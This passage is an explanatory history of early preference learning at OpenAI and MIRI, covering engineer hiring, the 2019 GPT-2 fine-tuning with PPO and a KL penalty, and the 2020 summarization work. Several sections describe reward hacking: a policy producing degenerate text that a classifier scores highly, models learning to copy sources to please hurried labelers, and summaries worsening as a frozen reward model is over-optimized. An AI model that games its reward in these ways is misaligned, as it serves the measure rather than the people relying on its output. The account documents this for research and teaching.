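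The guide listed openings at several organizations, including Ought, a nonprofit that tested ideas like amplification with human participants, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley.

| Employer | Job, November 2018 | Machine learning experience |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI safety team | Software engineer | Not required |
| MIRI | Software engineer | Not required |
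| Ought | Research engineer | Not required |
| OpenAI safety team | Machine learning engineer | Expected |
| DeepMind safety teams | Research engineer | Expected |
| CHAI | Visiting research engineer, 1–2 years | Expected |
| Google AI | Research software engineer | Expected |

This added a second route into the field without replacing the first. Leike had told Wiblin and Harris in March that a PhD was not strictly necessary for research engineering, although he recommended one to anyone able to do it. He put less weight than Amodei on how quickly someone can implement models as a test of whether research suits them, and more on whether they become obsessed with unanswered questions and can explain new ideas clearly. Olsson's guide, published eight months later, centered on Amodei's test, which makes sense for people who wanted to become engineers. In February 2022, 80,000 Hours added a note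 to the guide saying that the need for software engineers seemed even greater, and linked to an appeal by the engineer Andy Jones.

### How far one success generalizes

OpenAI's safety team hired Ziegler even though he had no doctorate and only weeks of serious practice in machine learning. He thought he got the job mainly by showing in the interviews that he could write RL code quickly and make it work, which is good evidence of what the team valued. His case is much weaker evidence of the next applicant's chances.

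Ziegler said he didn't think many people had tried the same thing, and he called his knowledge at the end of the six weeks "pretty shaky." He had a strong background in computer science, advice from the person who ran the team, a housemate who worked with him for up to 12 hours a day, and enough money to go without a job for months. Olsson stressed her luck in asking OpenAI for work in 2016, just when it needed software engineers, and believed her life would have been different if she had left her doctorate in another year. Even so, when Wiblin asked what share of software developers could make a similar change, she guessed that most could.

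The few other cases from the time are less encouraging. Ziegler recalled a couple of good software engineers who did trials with the safety team and gave up because they found machine learning too painful. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, gave MIRI $150,000 to support programmers and other technical people while they retrained for three to six months. Buck Shlegeris, who handled recruiting for MIRI and chose the recipients, later reported on the first two to finish. Both had reproduced several deep RL papers, as Ziegler had, but only one had found a job in AI safety, while the other had become a data scientist. Two people are far too few to estimate a success rate, and Shlegeris had picked them as strong candidates, but their results show that someone could complete the recommended practice and still not get a job in AI safety.

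### MIRI recruits engineers for a different program

MIRI was also looking for engineers at the time, for reasons that had little to do with human feedback. *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) had already announced an interest in "exceptional software engineers" and a stronger push to try out ideas in working programs. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), published three weeks after the Ziegler interview, explained that until recently the institute had known how to speed up its research only by adding an unusual type of mathematician. Its new projects involved building software to test the researchers' intuitions, so it now believed that excellent engineers from many backgrounds could contribute, even without a PhD, machine learning experience or previous research.

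MIRI's software was very different from OpenAI's. MIRI expected that advanced systems built like current neural networks would be too opaque to make safe, so it was looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors. The staff wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language with roots in mathematical logic. They first wanted to understand concepts such as optimization more clearly, and did not expect useful applications soon. MIRI decided to keep most of this research private by default, so outsiders had little basis for judging whether the engineers sped it up.

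MIRI's recruiting suggests that the preference-learning experiments did not create all of the early demand for engineers. MIRI attributed its hiring to its own new research directions, better finances and alarm at the speed of progress in machine learning. Its spending rose from $2.1 million in 2017 to about $3.5 million in 2018, and MIRI (2018) said that donations had allowed it to recruit more widely and pay competitive salaries. OpenAI and MIRI were also recruiting some of the same people. Ziegler had offers from both, and one of the engineers who gave up on machine learning after a trial at OpenAI went to work for MIRI.

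The institute wanted to hire ten research staff in 2018 and 2019. By September 2018 it had hired two, both software engineers, according to MIRI (2018). They were Shlegeris, who had worked at PayPal, and Ben Weinstein-Raun, who came from the self-driving car company Cruise. In November it announced a third, Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer. It also ran eight workshops on AI risk for computer scientists that year. Through these it made one full-time hire and found about ten people with good prospects of joining in 2019.

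In November 2018, Buck Shlegeris hoped to hire dozens of engineers at MIRI and expected to hire about ten over the next year, but MIRI hired only about five. He explained that the work had turned out to need more selective hiring, because small differences in ability led to large differences in output. Abstract Haskell code made programmers who understood it more productive but held back those who did not. Engineers also had to decide for themselves what to work on, since MIRI had few managers. Shlegeris thought that with more managers, MIRI could plausibly have hired some very good engineers who did not fit the way it worked.

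## Fine-tuning GPT-2 with labelers in the loop, 2019

In 2018, most of OpenAI's safety team worked on a language project that led to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., September 2019). The paper describes training GPT-2 on people's choices between pieces of text. Ziegler, whom the team had hired as an engineer, shared first authorship with Nisan Stiennon. The other six authors included Christiano, Irving and Amodei.

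Unlike the robots of 2017, which began by moving at random, GPT-2 had already learned to write passable English by predicting text from web pages, so the labels only had to steer it. The researchers used a version with 774 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and gave it four tasks. In two of them, it continued a book excerpt for about a sentence, and labelers picked the happiest continuation in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. In the third task it summarized news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and in the fourth it summarized posts from the discussion site Reddit. The Reddit collection is called TL;DR, short for "too long; didn't read," which users write above a summary of their own post.

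### One choice among four

Labelers saw four outputs at a time instead of two. Reading a news article takes much longer than watching a two-second clip, and with four summaries to judge, a labeler gives more information for each article read. The Bradley-Terry formula extends easily:

probability that the person picks A = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b) + exp(c) + exp(d))

If the reward model scores the four outputs 2, 1, 0 and 0, it predicts that the person will pick A 61 percent of the time and B 22 percent. The penalty, again the negative logarithm of that probability, is 0.49 if the person picks A and 1.49 if the person picks B. (The formula in the paper lacks the minus sign.)

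An earlier version of the system asked for ratings from 1 to 10, which made it hard to tell good labelers from bad ones. Careful labelers used the scale differently, and everyone's ratings drifted as the outputs changed during training. When most ratings were 7 or 8, a careless labeler could get past the quality checks with a simple strategy.

A reward model for text has to process language, so the researchers built it from a second copy of GPT-2, with a new final layer that outputs a single number. They tried several times to save computation by using one network as both policy and reward model, but could not make it work. The policy trained on 2 million of its own outputs, while there were at most 60,000 labels, so to keep performing well at both tasks, the shared network had to train on the same labels so many times that it memorized them.

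### PPO and the KL penalty

The researchers trained the policy with PPO, the algorithm that Ziegler had practiced on before he was hired. Each run had 2 million episodes, and each episode consisted of a prompt and the policy's output. On the style tasks, the policy generated 1,024 outputs at a time, the reward model scored them, and PPO went over the batch four times before the policy generated the next batch. PPO predicts how well the policy will do, then makes the words in better-than-expected outputs more likely and the words in worse-than-expected outputs less likely.

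Training on the same batch four times is efficient, but after the first update the policy differs from the one that generated the outputs. PPO therefore limits how much a batch can change the policy, as TRPO did for the robots. For each token (a word or piece of a word), it divides the new probability by the old one and gives no credit for moving this ratio beyond a set limit. The limit is 20 percent in Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a detailed study of OpenAI's released code. If the policy gave "smiled" a 10 percent chance when it generated a sentence, it gains nothing from that batch by raising the chance above 12 percent.

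These limits apply to one batch at a time, and a run had thousands of batches, so the policy could still end up far from ordinary English. The researchers prevented this with a KL penalty, an idea they took from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues:

reward = score − β × log(p / q)

The score comes from the reward model, p is the policy's current probability of producing the output, q is the original GPT-2's probability of producing it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose an output scores 1.5 and the policy is 100 times more likely to write it than GPT-2 was. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6. With β at 0.1, the value used for news summaries, the penalty is about 0.46 and the reward is about 1.04. The average of log(p / q) over the policy's outputs is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

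The penalty keeps the policy's writing varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model is reliable. In the style tasks, where labelers judged only the style, the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Ziegler and colleagues tested training without the penalty, replacing the labelers with a program trained to recognize positive Amazon reviews. The policy answered one prompt after another with strings like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily," which the program rated 99.97 percent likely to be positive.

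When the reward is known, a formula gives the best possible policy for any β. It multiplies each text's probability under the original model by exp(score / β), then rescales so the results add up to one. With β at 0.5, scoring one point higher than another text multiplies a text's probability relative to the other by about 7.4. With β at 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, so a small change in β can matter a lot. The researchers compared PPO with this ideal in the Amazon test. After 2 million episodes, the policy's reward was well below the best possible for its distance from the original model, and longer training closed most of the gap.

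### A controller for the penalty

Two runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended up at very different distances from GPT-2. Comparing them was then difficult, since a policy that moves farther usually earns a higher score. For the style tasks the researchers chose the distance in advance and let software adjust β to reach it:

error = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, kept between −0.2 and 0.2

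new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

The target KL for the sentiment task was 10. If the measured KL is 14, the error is 0.4, which the software cuts to 0.2, and β rises by 2 percent, from 0.100 to 0.102. If the measured KL is 9, the error is −0.1 and β falls by 1 percent. The cap keeps one unusual batch from changing the penalty much, but β still doubles in about 35 updates if the KL stays well above the target.

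For summaries, the researchers used a fixed β of 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit. In *Lecture 10*, a 2026 lecture from his course on training language models, Lambert says that developers now mostly use a small constant penalty, and that many who train models to reason or use tools have dropped the penalty.

### Labels that arrive during training

After the 2017 result on early labels, OpenAI built the new system for online data collection, with people judging the policy's text as it trained. A formula set how many labels had to be in before training could continue:

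labels required = starting labels + (total − starting labels) × (1 − (1 − progress)²)

Progress runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a run starts with 10,000 labels and will use 60,000 in all. At the halfway point, (1 − 0.5)² is 0.25, so three quarters of the remaining 50,000 labels, or 37,500, are due. With the initial 10,000, that makes 47,500, and training waits until they have all arrived. Only 3,125 labels fall in the last quarter of the run. As in 2017, the system collected the most labels early on, when the policy was changing fastest.

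To avoid waiting for labels, the software sent out questions ahead of time and kept at least 1,000 with the labelers. It trained the reward model before the first episode and 19 more times during the run, or roughly every 2,500 labels in this example. Each time, it started again from GPT-2 and made one pass through all the labels collected so far. Some questions mixed two outputs from the current policy with two from the original GPT-2, so the researchers could track how often labelers preferred the new policy.

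Freelancers at Scale AI, a data-labeling company, provided the answers. OpenAI reported that a label typically came back about 30 minutes after the policy wrote the text. Scale AI's account of the project, *OpenAI achieves 1M data points/week with low-latency, high-quality human preference labeling*, gives a rate of about 5,000 labels an hour. At that rate, 60,000 labels take at least twelve hours.

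### Why the system was hard to run

Ziegler and colleagues found that, at the scale of GPT-2, a live system combining data collection, reward-model training and PPO was slow to build and hard to fix. A bug in any one of them stopped all three. The researchers also had trouble improving one part alone, because its inputs changed whenever the other parts did. They could often debug a live run only by switching briefly to an offline one, for instance by training a reward model separately on stored labels. They then went back to the live system until the next problem.

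Quality control was even harder. Scale AI said it had to maintain the quality of labels without having labelers check each other's work, because there was no time for a second opinion. It collected questions on which several trusted labelers agreed and hid them among the real ones. Software used freelancers' answers to these questions to estimate how reliable each freelancer was, and removed those who did badly.

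Scale AI needed time to identify a poor labeler, and until then that person's answers went into the reward model and could affect the policy's training. The hidden questions also became less useful during a run because they used text from the original GPT-2. As the policy changed, labelers could in principle tell them from the real questions. Ziegler and colleagues often did not learn that label quality had dropped until after a run had ended, sometimes well after.

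"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" does not report what the computing cost. When Hugging Face tried to repeat the summarization work in 2023, one run took almost four days and cost nearly $3,000 on a rented machine with eight GPUs, though it used them inefficiently. That was over a hundred times what an Atari run had cost in 2017. The code OpenAI released covers only offline training with a smaller GPT-2, so outsiders never got the live system, which had been the hardest part to build.

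### The reversed sign

The worst bug reversed the sign of the reward during the sentiment experiments without stopping training. It came from a refactor, which reorganizes code and is supposed to leave its behavior unchanged. The reversed reward should have taught the policy to write gibberish, but the bug also reversed the KL penalty, so the policy learned to write fluent text that people hated. Labelers had been told to treat sexually explicit continuations as strongly negative, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent.

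OpenAI has not published the faulty code. The video producer known as Writer gives a plausible reconstruction in *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*. In it, the error reversed the sign of the penalty, then reversed the sign of the whole reward, including the penalty. To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose β is 0.1 and the policy can write a cheerful sentence, an explicit one or gibberish. "Drift" is log(p / q), which is large for gibberish because GPT-2 would almost never write it.

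| Text | Score | Drift | Intended reward | Whole reward reversed | Penalty reversed as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful sentence | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Explicit sentence | −2 | 5 | −2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Gibberish | −2 | 50 | −7 | 7 | −3 |

With the intended reward, the cheerful sentence earns the highest reward. Reversing the whole reward favors gibberish, because the policy is then rewarded for drifting away from GPT-2 as well as for a low score. If the bug also reverses the penalty, its two reversals cancel, and the policy is again penalized for drifting. Only the score remains reversed, so the text with the highest reward is the one people dislike most among those GPT-2 might plausibly write.

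The labelers did their job correctly. As they kept rejecting explicit text, the reward model learned more precisely what they disliked, and the reversed sign trained the policy to produce it. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem when training had finished. They suggested letting labelers halt a run, as Toyota's Andon cord lets any assembly-line worker stop production. An automatic alarm might also have worked, because the system was built to measure how often labelers preferred the new policy to the original GPT-2, and that rate should have dropped sharply.

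A standard software test would have had trouble catching this, so someone had to read the output. The program ran to the end, the reward it was maximizing presumably went up, and the text was grammatical.

### Results on style

The style tasks needed few labels. In the final evaluation, three labelers compared the models' continuations for each of 1,024 excerpts, and the majority vote determined the winner. With 5,000 labels, the trained model beat the original GPT-2 on 88 percent of excerpts for sentiment and 86 percent for descriptiveness. Using 20,000 labels instead made almost no difference.

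In one excerpt, several people walk up to the counter of a police station. The original GPT-2 had the constable ask, "Hello, can I help you?" After training for positive sentiment, the model had him wave them in, "his eyes twinkling as he listened to their tales."

For 77 percent of excerpts, labelers also preferred this model to one trained with the Amazon review program, which was a serious alternative that needed no new labels. A positive product review differs from a happy moment in a novel, and a few thousand direct judgments captured that difference better than the program did.

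### Summaries that copied

The summarization models, trained on up to 60,000 labels, learned to copy. They took 71 percent of their summary sentences on TL;DR and 98 percent on news word for word from the source. Labelers liked the copying enough to prefer these summaries to ones people had written.

| Opponent of the model with 60,000 live labels | Model's wins, TL;DR | Model's wins, news |
|---|---|---|
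| Original GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 trained to imitate human summaries | 97% | 80% |
| Summaries written by people | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the source | 45% | 40% |

As the last row shows, labelers preferred the first three sentences of the text to the trained model's summaries, even though copying them requires no training. They also preferred the copied sentences to the human summaries on 97 percent of Reddit posts and 89 percent of articles. OpenAI's researchers disagreed with the labelers and found the human summaries accurate and better at conveying the main point. Some Reddit summaries are poor. One that Ziegler and colleagues print, for a long post about a musician, reads "Emma music gud yes very love magic." Poor human summaries might explain some of the labelers' preference on Reddit posts, but not on news articles.

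The advantage of copying was accuracy. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset. The copying model's summaries were accurate in 26 cases on TL;DR and 29 on news, compared with 8 and 19 for the model that imitated human summaries, which often swapped names or joined unrelated facts. A model trained with RL from the imitating model copied far less, but only 11 of its TL;DR summaries and 20 of its news summaries were accurate.

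Labelers rejected accurate summaries written by people, which a preference for accuracy doesn't explain. The researchers suspected that labelers paid to work quickly were taking a shortcut, since checking whether a summary copies the article is much faster than judging whether it is good. The agreement figures fit this explanation only loosely. Two people choosing at random among four options would agree 25 percent of the time.

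| Who agreed on the best of four | Sentiment | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Two labelers | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

(In the main text of the paper, 38 and 46 percent appear as the agreement between researchers and labelers. The figures here are from the more detailed table in its appendix.)

Even the researchers disagreed with each other on almost four questions in ten, so some of the noise came from the task. On TL;DR, however, labelers agreed with each other more often than with the researchers. This may mean that the labelers shared a standard that the researchers did not, but the margins of error are too wide to be sure. Scale AI's hidden questions could not have exposed a shared shortcut, because they were questions on which trusted labelers had agreed. If those labelers favored copying, a freelancer who also favored it would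 pass.

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that poor label quality had limited their results, and that collecting labels live had made the quality worse. This complicates the argument that such projects mainly needed better engineers, because the team had built a difficult distributed system, and that system made it harder to notice that labelers were rewarding the wrong thing.

### Whether live labels were worth it

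On the style tasks, live labeling made no difference compared with offline collection, in which labelers judge only text from the original GPT-2. With 5,000 labels each, the offline model won 50 percent of comparisons against the live-labeled model on sentiment and 48 percent on descriptiveness. Perhaps a policy that learns a simple style and stays close to GPT-2 produces only text that the early labels cover.

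Collecting labels during training seemed to help with summaries. With 60,000 labels each, the online model beat the offline one on 64 percent of Reddit posts and 65 percent of news articles. Ziegler and colleagues give 71 percent for the Reddit posts in their introduction and do not explain the difference. They also found that the offline model's summaries were often inaccurate.

But each of these percentages compares one trained model with one other. With 1,024 articles, a 64 percent win rate is very unlikely to come from chance in the choice of articles, but it could easily come from chance in training. On TL;DR, the model trained on 60,000 labels won only 40 percent of comparisons with a model trained on half as many, and there is no obvious reason for more labels to hurt.

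The automatic scores are no more reliable. ROUGE, a standard measure, counts how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. On news, the online model's average ROUGE score was 28.7 and the offline model's was 25.6. The researchers could not afford to repeat runs with human labels, so they warned that this gap might be "largely noise". Their other results support the warning, since an online model with 15,000 labels scored 29.6, higher than the 27.0 of one with 30,000. On TL;DR, the online and offline models were almost level, at 11.2 and 11.1.

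The comparison was also unfair to offline collection because the team, expecting to need live labels, collected the offline ones through the same fast system. A second labeler or a researcher can check offline labels before training, but nobody checked these. The experiment doesn't show how well a policy would do if its labels were collected more carefully and contained fewer surprises.

For future work, Ziegler and colleagues chose to collect data in batches. Labelers would judge a large set of outputs, the researchers would train a reward model on those judgments and then a policy against it, and labelers would judge a new set from that policy. Each batch could take days, which would leave time to find bad labels before training on them, and engineers could run and debug one stage at a time. Labelers would still judge the policy's new behavior, but less often. The team had not tested this,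 but cited a 2016 study of dialogue systems in which simulations showed batches working about as well as live training.

Recent evidence suggests that fresh labels help more than the 2019 results could show. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind study, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) compared training a 9-billion-parameter model on offline labels, in batches of 25,600 choices, and with updates after every 64 choices. Offline training did much worse than the rest, needing more than 200,000 choices to match what their best method achieved with 20,000. That method also picked the pairs of answers about which the reward model was least certain, so live updates account for only part of the gain. In earlier live methods, performance eventually collapsed during training, and the researchers had to change the training formula to prevent it.

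A larger AI model made the choices in this study in place of human labelers. It answered at once, never took shortcuts to save time and needed no quality checks. Asghari and colleagues could therefore measure the benefit of live labels without the delays and careless answers that had led OpenAI's team to give up live labeling.

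## Summarization with larger models and trained labelers, 2020

In September 2020, OpenAI's safety researchers published a second attempt at summarizing Reddit posts. Stiennon and colleagues replaced GPT-2 with GPT-3-style models of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. They also gave up live labeling and personally trained the labelers. The 2019 paper's two lead authors both worked on the project, and Christiano led the team.

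### Batches in place of live labels

The team collected labels in batches, as Ziegler and colleagues had proposed the year before. Labelers now compared summaries two at a time, and each new reward model trained on all the comparisons collected so far. (The 2020 paper's term for this is "offline," although the labels cover later policies as well as the first one.)

The team trained reward models on about 10,800 comparisons, then 41,900, 47,100 and 64,700, according to totals added up from the paper's appendix. It had no systematic plan for choosing which models' summaries to label, and thought a simpler, more orderly procedure would probably work as well. Fewer than a quarter of the comparisons in the final dataset included a summary from a policy trained with RL.

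Some of the other summaries came from best-of-N sampling, which requires no RL. A model writes, say, 64 summaries of one post, the reward model scores them, and the software keeps the highest-scoring one. This is a slow way to produce summaries, but it let the researchers test a new reward model without a PPO run. Labelers found summaries from best-of-N and PPO about equally good when the average predicted reward was the same.

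Because they worked in separate stages, the researchers had time to train each reward model more than once. They tried at least seven learning rates, which set how much each update changes the network, and between three and ten random seeds. Then they kept the version that best predicted comparisons it had not trained on. The 2019 system retrained its reward model 19 times during a single run, which left little time for such a search.

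The policy also had a better starting point for RL, because the researchers first trained it to imitate summaries written by Reddit users. They used only posts whose summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens, partly because very short summaries were usually poor. They did not train it on news articles, where copying the first few sentences gives a summary that is hard to beat.

### A separate value network

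PPO predicts the reward each summary will receive. If the prediction for a post is 1.0 and the summary receives 1.6, training raises the probability of the words in that summary. In 2019 one network both wrote the text and made this prediction. Early in training the predictions are poor, and correcting them changes parameters the network also uses to write. Stiennon and colleagues found that these corrections could partly destroy what the policy had learned from pretraining, its earlier training on a large body of text.

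"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" used a value network separate from the policy to predict reward. The value network started as a copy of the reward model, so it could already score summaries. In a direct test, this setup earned clearly more reward than a network shared with the policy. It was also simpler to reason about, but it required memory for another network as large as the policy.

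### Hiring and training the labelers

The researchers began by comparing many summaries themselves. They hired a few labelers to do the same, discussed the disagreements, then wrote instructions for a larger group. The instructions list six qualities of a summary in rough order of importance, from capturing the essence of a post to matching its style. The 2019 instructions for Reddit posts were only a few lines long.

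New labelers came from Upwork, a freelancing site, and from two labeling companies, Scale AI and Lionbridge. They were first paid to train on a shared set of comparisons, and for some of these they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept people who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. It hired about 80 contractors, according to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. OpenAI paid them by the hour, so they earned no more by rushing.

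For each comparison, the labeler first read the summaries without seeing the post and wrote down what each seemed to mean. This catches vague wording that someone who has just read the post might miss. The labeler then read the post and used a nine-point scale to record which summary was better and how sure they were.

About 10 to 20 percent of the questions each labeler answered also went to other labelers. The team used these to measure agreement and to show labelers where they differed. The researchers sometimes did the same comparisons themselves. Labelers could discuss hard cases in a chat room or at office hours, and occasionally on a video call with a researcher. The team dismissed the weakest labelers and kept the good ones for the whole project.

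All this ran on a website the team built. Each labeler had a profile, so the researchers could give different people different batches. The site had separate screens for the first impressions, the comparisons and numerical ratings, and it let labelers explain a choice or object to a question. It sent the answers to a central database. This was ordinary web development, and a labeling website was the first task Ziegler had named in 2018 for a software engineer with no machine learning experience.

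Labelers' standards may also change slowly over a long project. Most batches therefore included comparisons between a summary written by a Reddit user and one from a supervised model, which had only learned to imitate human summaries. A change in how often labelers chose the user's summary would have suggested that their standards were shifting, but the rate stayed roughly constant.

### How well labelers and researchers agreed

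Labelers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time (standard error 2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time (standard error 4 points), a difference that could be due to chance. Choosing at random would produce agreement half the time. In 2019, by contrast, researchers had agreed with each other on Reddit questions much more often than with labelers.

The 77 percent figure covers only pairs of summaries from the smaller supervised model. The team estimates 73 percent for all the labels that trained the reward model. Some of the remaining disagreement is hard to avoid. For example, labelers split four to three over two summaries of a post by someone anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. The summary that four labelers chose covers more of the post but wrongly claims that the writer has doubts about trying on dresses. The other is accurate but mentions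 only a fear of crying and offending the future mother-in-law. When researchers discussed such cases with each other, their agreement rose to about 95 percent.

Excluding labelers with low agreement did not make the reward model more accurate, and excluding low-confidence labels made it less accurate. Using the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 percent, but the team usually paid for one label per comparison so that it could collect more comparisons.

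The trained labelers' judgments also help show what went wrong in 2019, when labelers usually preferred the first three sentences of a text to a human summary. In 2020, copied sentences did poorly on Reddit posts. Better labeling is a likely reason for the change, although the team had also removed many of the worst human summaries.

On news articles, the trained labelers still favored the copied sentences, rating them 6.2 out of 7 on average against 5.5 for the human summaries. The researchers reviewed a sample of 143 judgments and found 20 in which the labeler had rated the copied sentences at least three points higher, usually with good reason. Thirteen of those 20 human summaries left out a key point, and ten contained information that was not in the article. The human summaries were probably highlights from news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline. Careless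 labeling may therefore explain less of the 2019 result on news than the team had thought.

### Four large networks in memory

PPO training in 2020 used four networks of equal size: the policy, the value network, the reward model, and a reference model, which was a frozen copy of the supervised model. The KL penalty measured how far the policy had drifted from the reference model. Stiennon and colleagues do not report how much memory the four networks took, but their settings allow a rough estimate.

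The researchers stored parameters as 32-bit numbers, which take 4 bytes each, because this improved RL. They trained with Adam, a standard method that needs three more numbers for every parameter: the latest gradient, which gives the direction of the next change, and two running averages. A network in training therefore takes about 16 bytes per parameter, while a frozen one takes about 4.

| Network, 6.7 billion parameters | Bytes per parameter | Estimated memory |
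|---|---|---|
| Policy (training) | 16 | 107 GB |
| Value network (training) | 16 | 107 GB |
| Reward model (frozen) | 4 | 27 GB |
| Reference model (frozen) | 4 | 27 GB |
| Total | | 268 GB |

This assumes that all four networks were in memory at once, with 32-bit numbers throughout and no memory-saving techniques. The supervised models were trained with 16-bit parameters, and storing the reference model in that format would save about 13 GB.

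The estimate also leaves out activations, the intermediate results that a network keeps while it trains on a batch, which can take up a lot of memory. Hugging Face found that OpenAI's released 2019 code ran out of memory on eight GPUs with 16 GB each and needed eight with 32 GB each. That code trains a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, for which the same arithmetic gives about 3 GB.

By this estimate, the 2019 policy, with 774 million parameters, took about 12 GB, so engineers could put a full copy on each 32 GB GPU and divide the batch among the copies. The 2020 policy, at 107 GB, would not fit on one such GPU. Its engineers would have had to split the network across several GPUs, which must exchange data throughout every calculation, so a fault or delay on one holds up the others.

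### What one run cost

RL on the larger model took about 320 GPU-days, or five days on 64 GPUs with perfect scaling. The policy generates each summary one token at a time, up to 48 tokens. A run of a million summaries in batches of 256 repeats this process about 3,900 times, so a small delay per token adds up.

Hugging Face's 2023 attempt at the earlier summarization work cost a little under $100 per GPU-day, and at that rate the 2020 run would cost around $30,000. OpenAI may have paid much more or less, depending on the hardware, but an Atari run in 2017 had cost about $25. Mistakes and careful searches for the best settings were expensive at this scale. The team chose PPO's learning rates from a small number of experiments and a rough extrapolation from one model size to another.

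Labeling took thousands of hours. A thousand hours spread over roughly 65,000 comparisons is almost a minute each, so the average was probably several minutes, including training and discussion. Contractors in 2017 had needed three to five seconds to compare two clips. At the US minimum wage, which Christiano and colleagues had used for their cost estimate, a thousand hours would cost $7,250. Labeling and computing may therefore again have cost similar amounts, counting only the final RL run.

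### Help from outside the team

The nine authors relied on others for some of this engineering. In their acknowledgments, they thank Ben Mann, Tom Brown, Nick Ryder and Melanie Subbiah for training and evaluating the pretrained models. Each model had been trained on 200 to 300 billion tokens of text before the summarization work began. OpenAI's *Model Card* (2020) describes this pretraining step as the same one used for GPT-3. The authors thank six more people by name, and "many others," for improving and maintaining the computing infrastructure. They also thank Scott Gray for fast GPU kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a network's calculations on the chip.

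All eleven also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, as did four of the summarization authors: Ziegler, Jeff Wu, Alec Radford and Amodei. Brown had also worked on the 2017 preference-learning experiment. This overlap makes it hard to treat preference learning and GPT-3 as separate sources of demand for engineers. By 2020 the safety team's main experiment depended on the people and machines that had produced GPT-3, and a safety group elsewhere would have had to find or replace both. OpenAI acknowledged that not all researchers had access to so much computing power. It ended its announcement of the results by inviting people who wanted to work on the next questions to apply for jobs.

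OpenAI released 64,832 comparisons, the smaller trained model and code for running it, but withheld the larger model. The comparisons saved others the thousands of hours of labeling. In 2024 Hugging Face published a reproduction whose larger models did better than the one OpenAI had released.

### Better summaries from smaller models

Labelers preferred summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model to those written by Reddit users 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a supervised model ten times its size. They preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries about 70 percent of the time, and gave 45 percent of them a perfect overall score of 7, compared with 23 percent of the Reddit users' summaries.

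Part of the advantage came from length, because labelers tended to prefer longer summaries and the policies learned to write close to the length limit. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a formula that predicts a labeler's choice from the source of each summary and the ratio of their lengths, then set the lengths equal in the formula. The larger model's preference rate fell from 70 percent to 65 percent. Length accounted for about a third of its lead over a supervised model of the same size.

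The supervised models also had a small handicap because they were trained with 16-bit parameters, which the researchers forgot to correct before the human evaluations. They estimate that this had less effect than a 20 percent difference in model size would, which is too little to explain why a model ten times larger did worse.

A more serious gap in the evidence is the lack of a supervised model trained on equally expensive data. The team considered it too costly to pay people to spend thousands of hours writing good summaries. The supervised models instead imitated whatever summaries Reddit users had written. Feedback clearly improved the summaries more than enlarging these models did, but a supervised model trained on carefully written examples might have come closer to the results achieved with feedback.

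The experiment also does not show how much the move to batches helped, because Stiennon and colleagues changed the models, the starting point, the labelers and the timing of labels all at once, and ran no live system for comparison. The starting point alone may explain why the new policies did not become copiers. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues found that after RL, a model that had first learned to imitate human summaries copied 6 percent of its sentences from the Reddit posts it summarized, while a model that went straight to RL copied 71 percent.

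The team found that doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the number of parameters raised it by about 1.8. Within the range it tested, up to 64,000 comparisons and 13 billion parameters, larger networks were therefore a good alternative to more labels, which favored teams with engineers who could train them.

The feedback models also summarized news without further training. The larger model's summaries were little more than half as long as the human ones but averaged 5.3 out of 7, compared with 5.5 for the human summaries. When OpenAI adjusted for length, the model's ratings were higher.

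### When a policy optimizes the reward model too far

Freezing the reward model brought back the danger from 2017 that a policy would exploit the reward model's errors. To measure how soon this becomes a problem, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths, and asked labelers to compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones.

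Optimizing a little against the reward model improved the summaries, but with further optimization labelers liked them less even as the predicted reward kept rising. Eventually, summaries with higher scores were on average worse. The final policies had KL divergences of 14 and 18 from the supervised model. A policy with a divergence of 250 began its summary of a post about a colleague watching Netflix with "employee stubbornly postponees replacement citing personal reasons despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" It used many of the same phrases for posts about a broken fridge and a girlfriend's former partner, though the gist of each post was still just recognizable.

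The final reward models made milder errors in tests. About two thirds of the training posts concerned relationships, and many asked for advice. The researchers took human summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and added "What should I do?" to the end of each. The smaller reward model scored the altered version higher about two thirds of the time, and the larger one did so a quarter of the time. But the larger model scored a post's title written twice above the same title written once in 42 percent of cases, compared with 15 percent for the smaller model.

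To limit the damage, the team kept a KL penalty with β at 0.05 and collected new labels on the policies' own output. About 8,700 of the last 17,600 comparisons were between two summaries from the same policy, which was one of three trained against the previous reward model. Neither measure indicates when to stop, and the predicted reward doesn't either, because it rises throughout. Someone has to read the summaries to find the limit, so the team needed reliable labelers as much for that as for training the model.

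### The three experiments compared

| | 2017: robots and Atari | 2019: GPT-2 | 2020: summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
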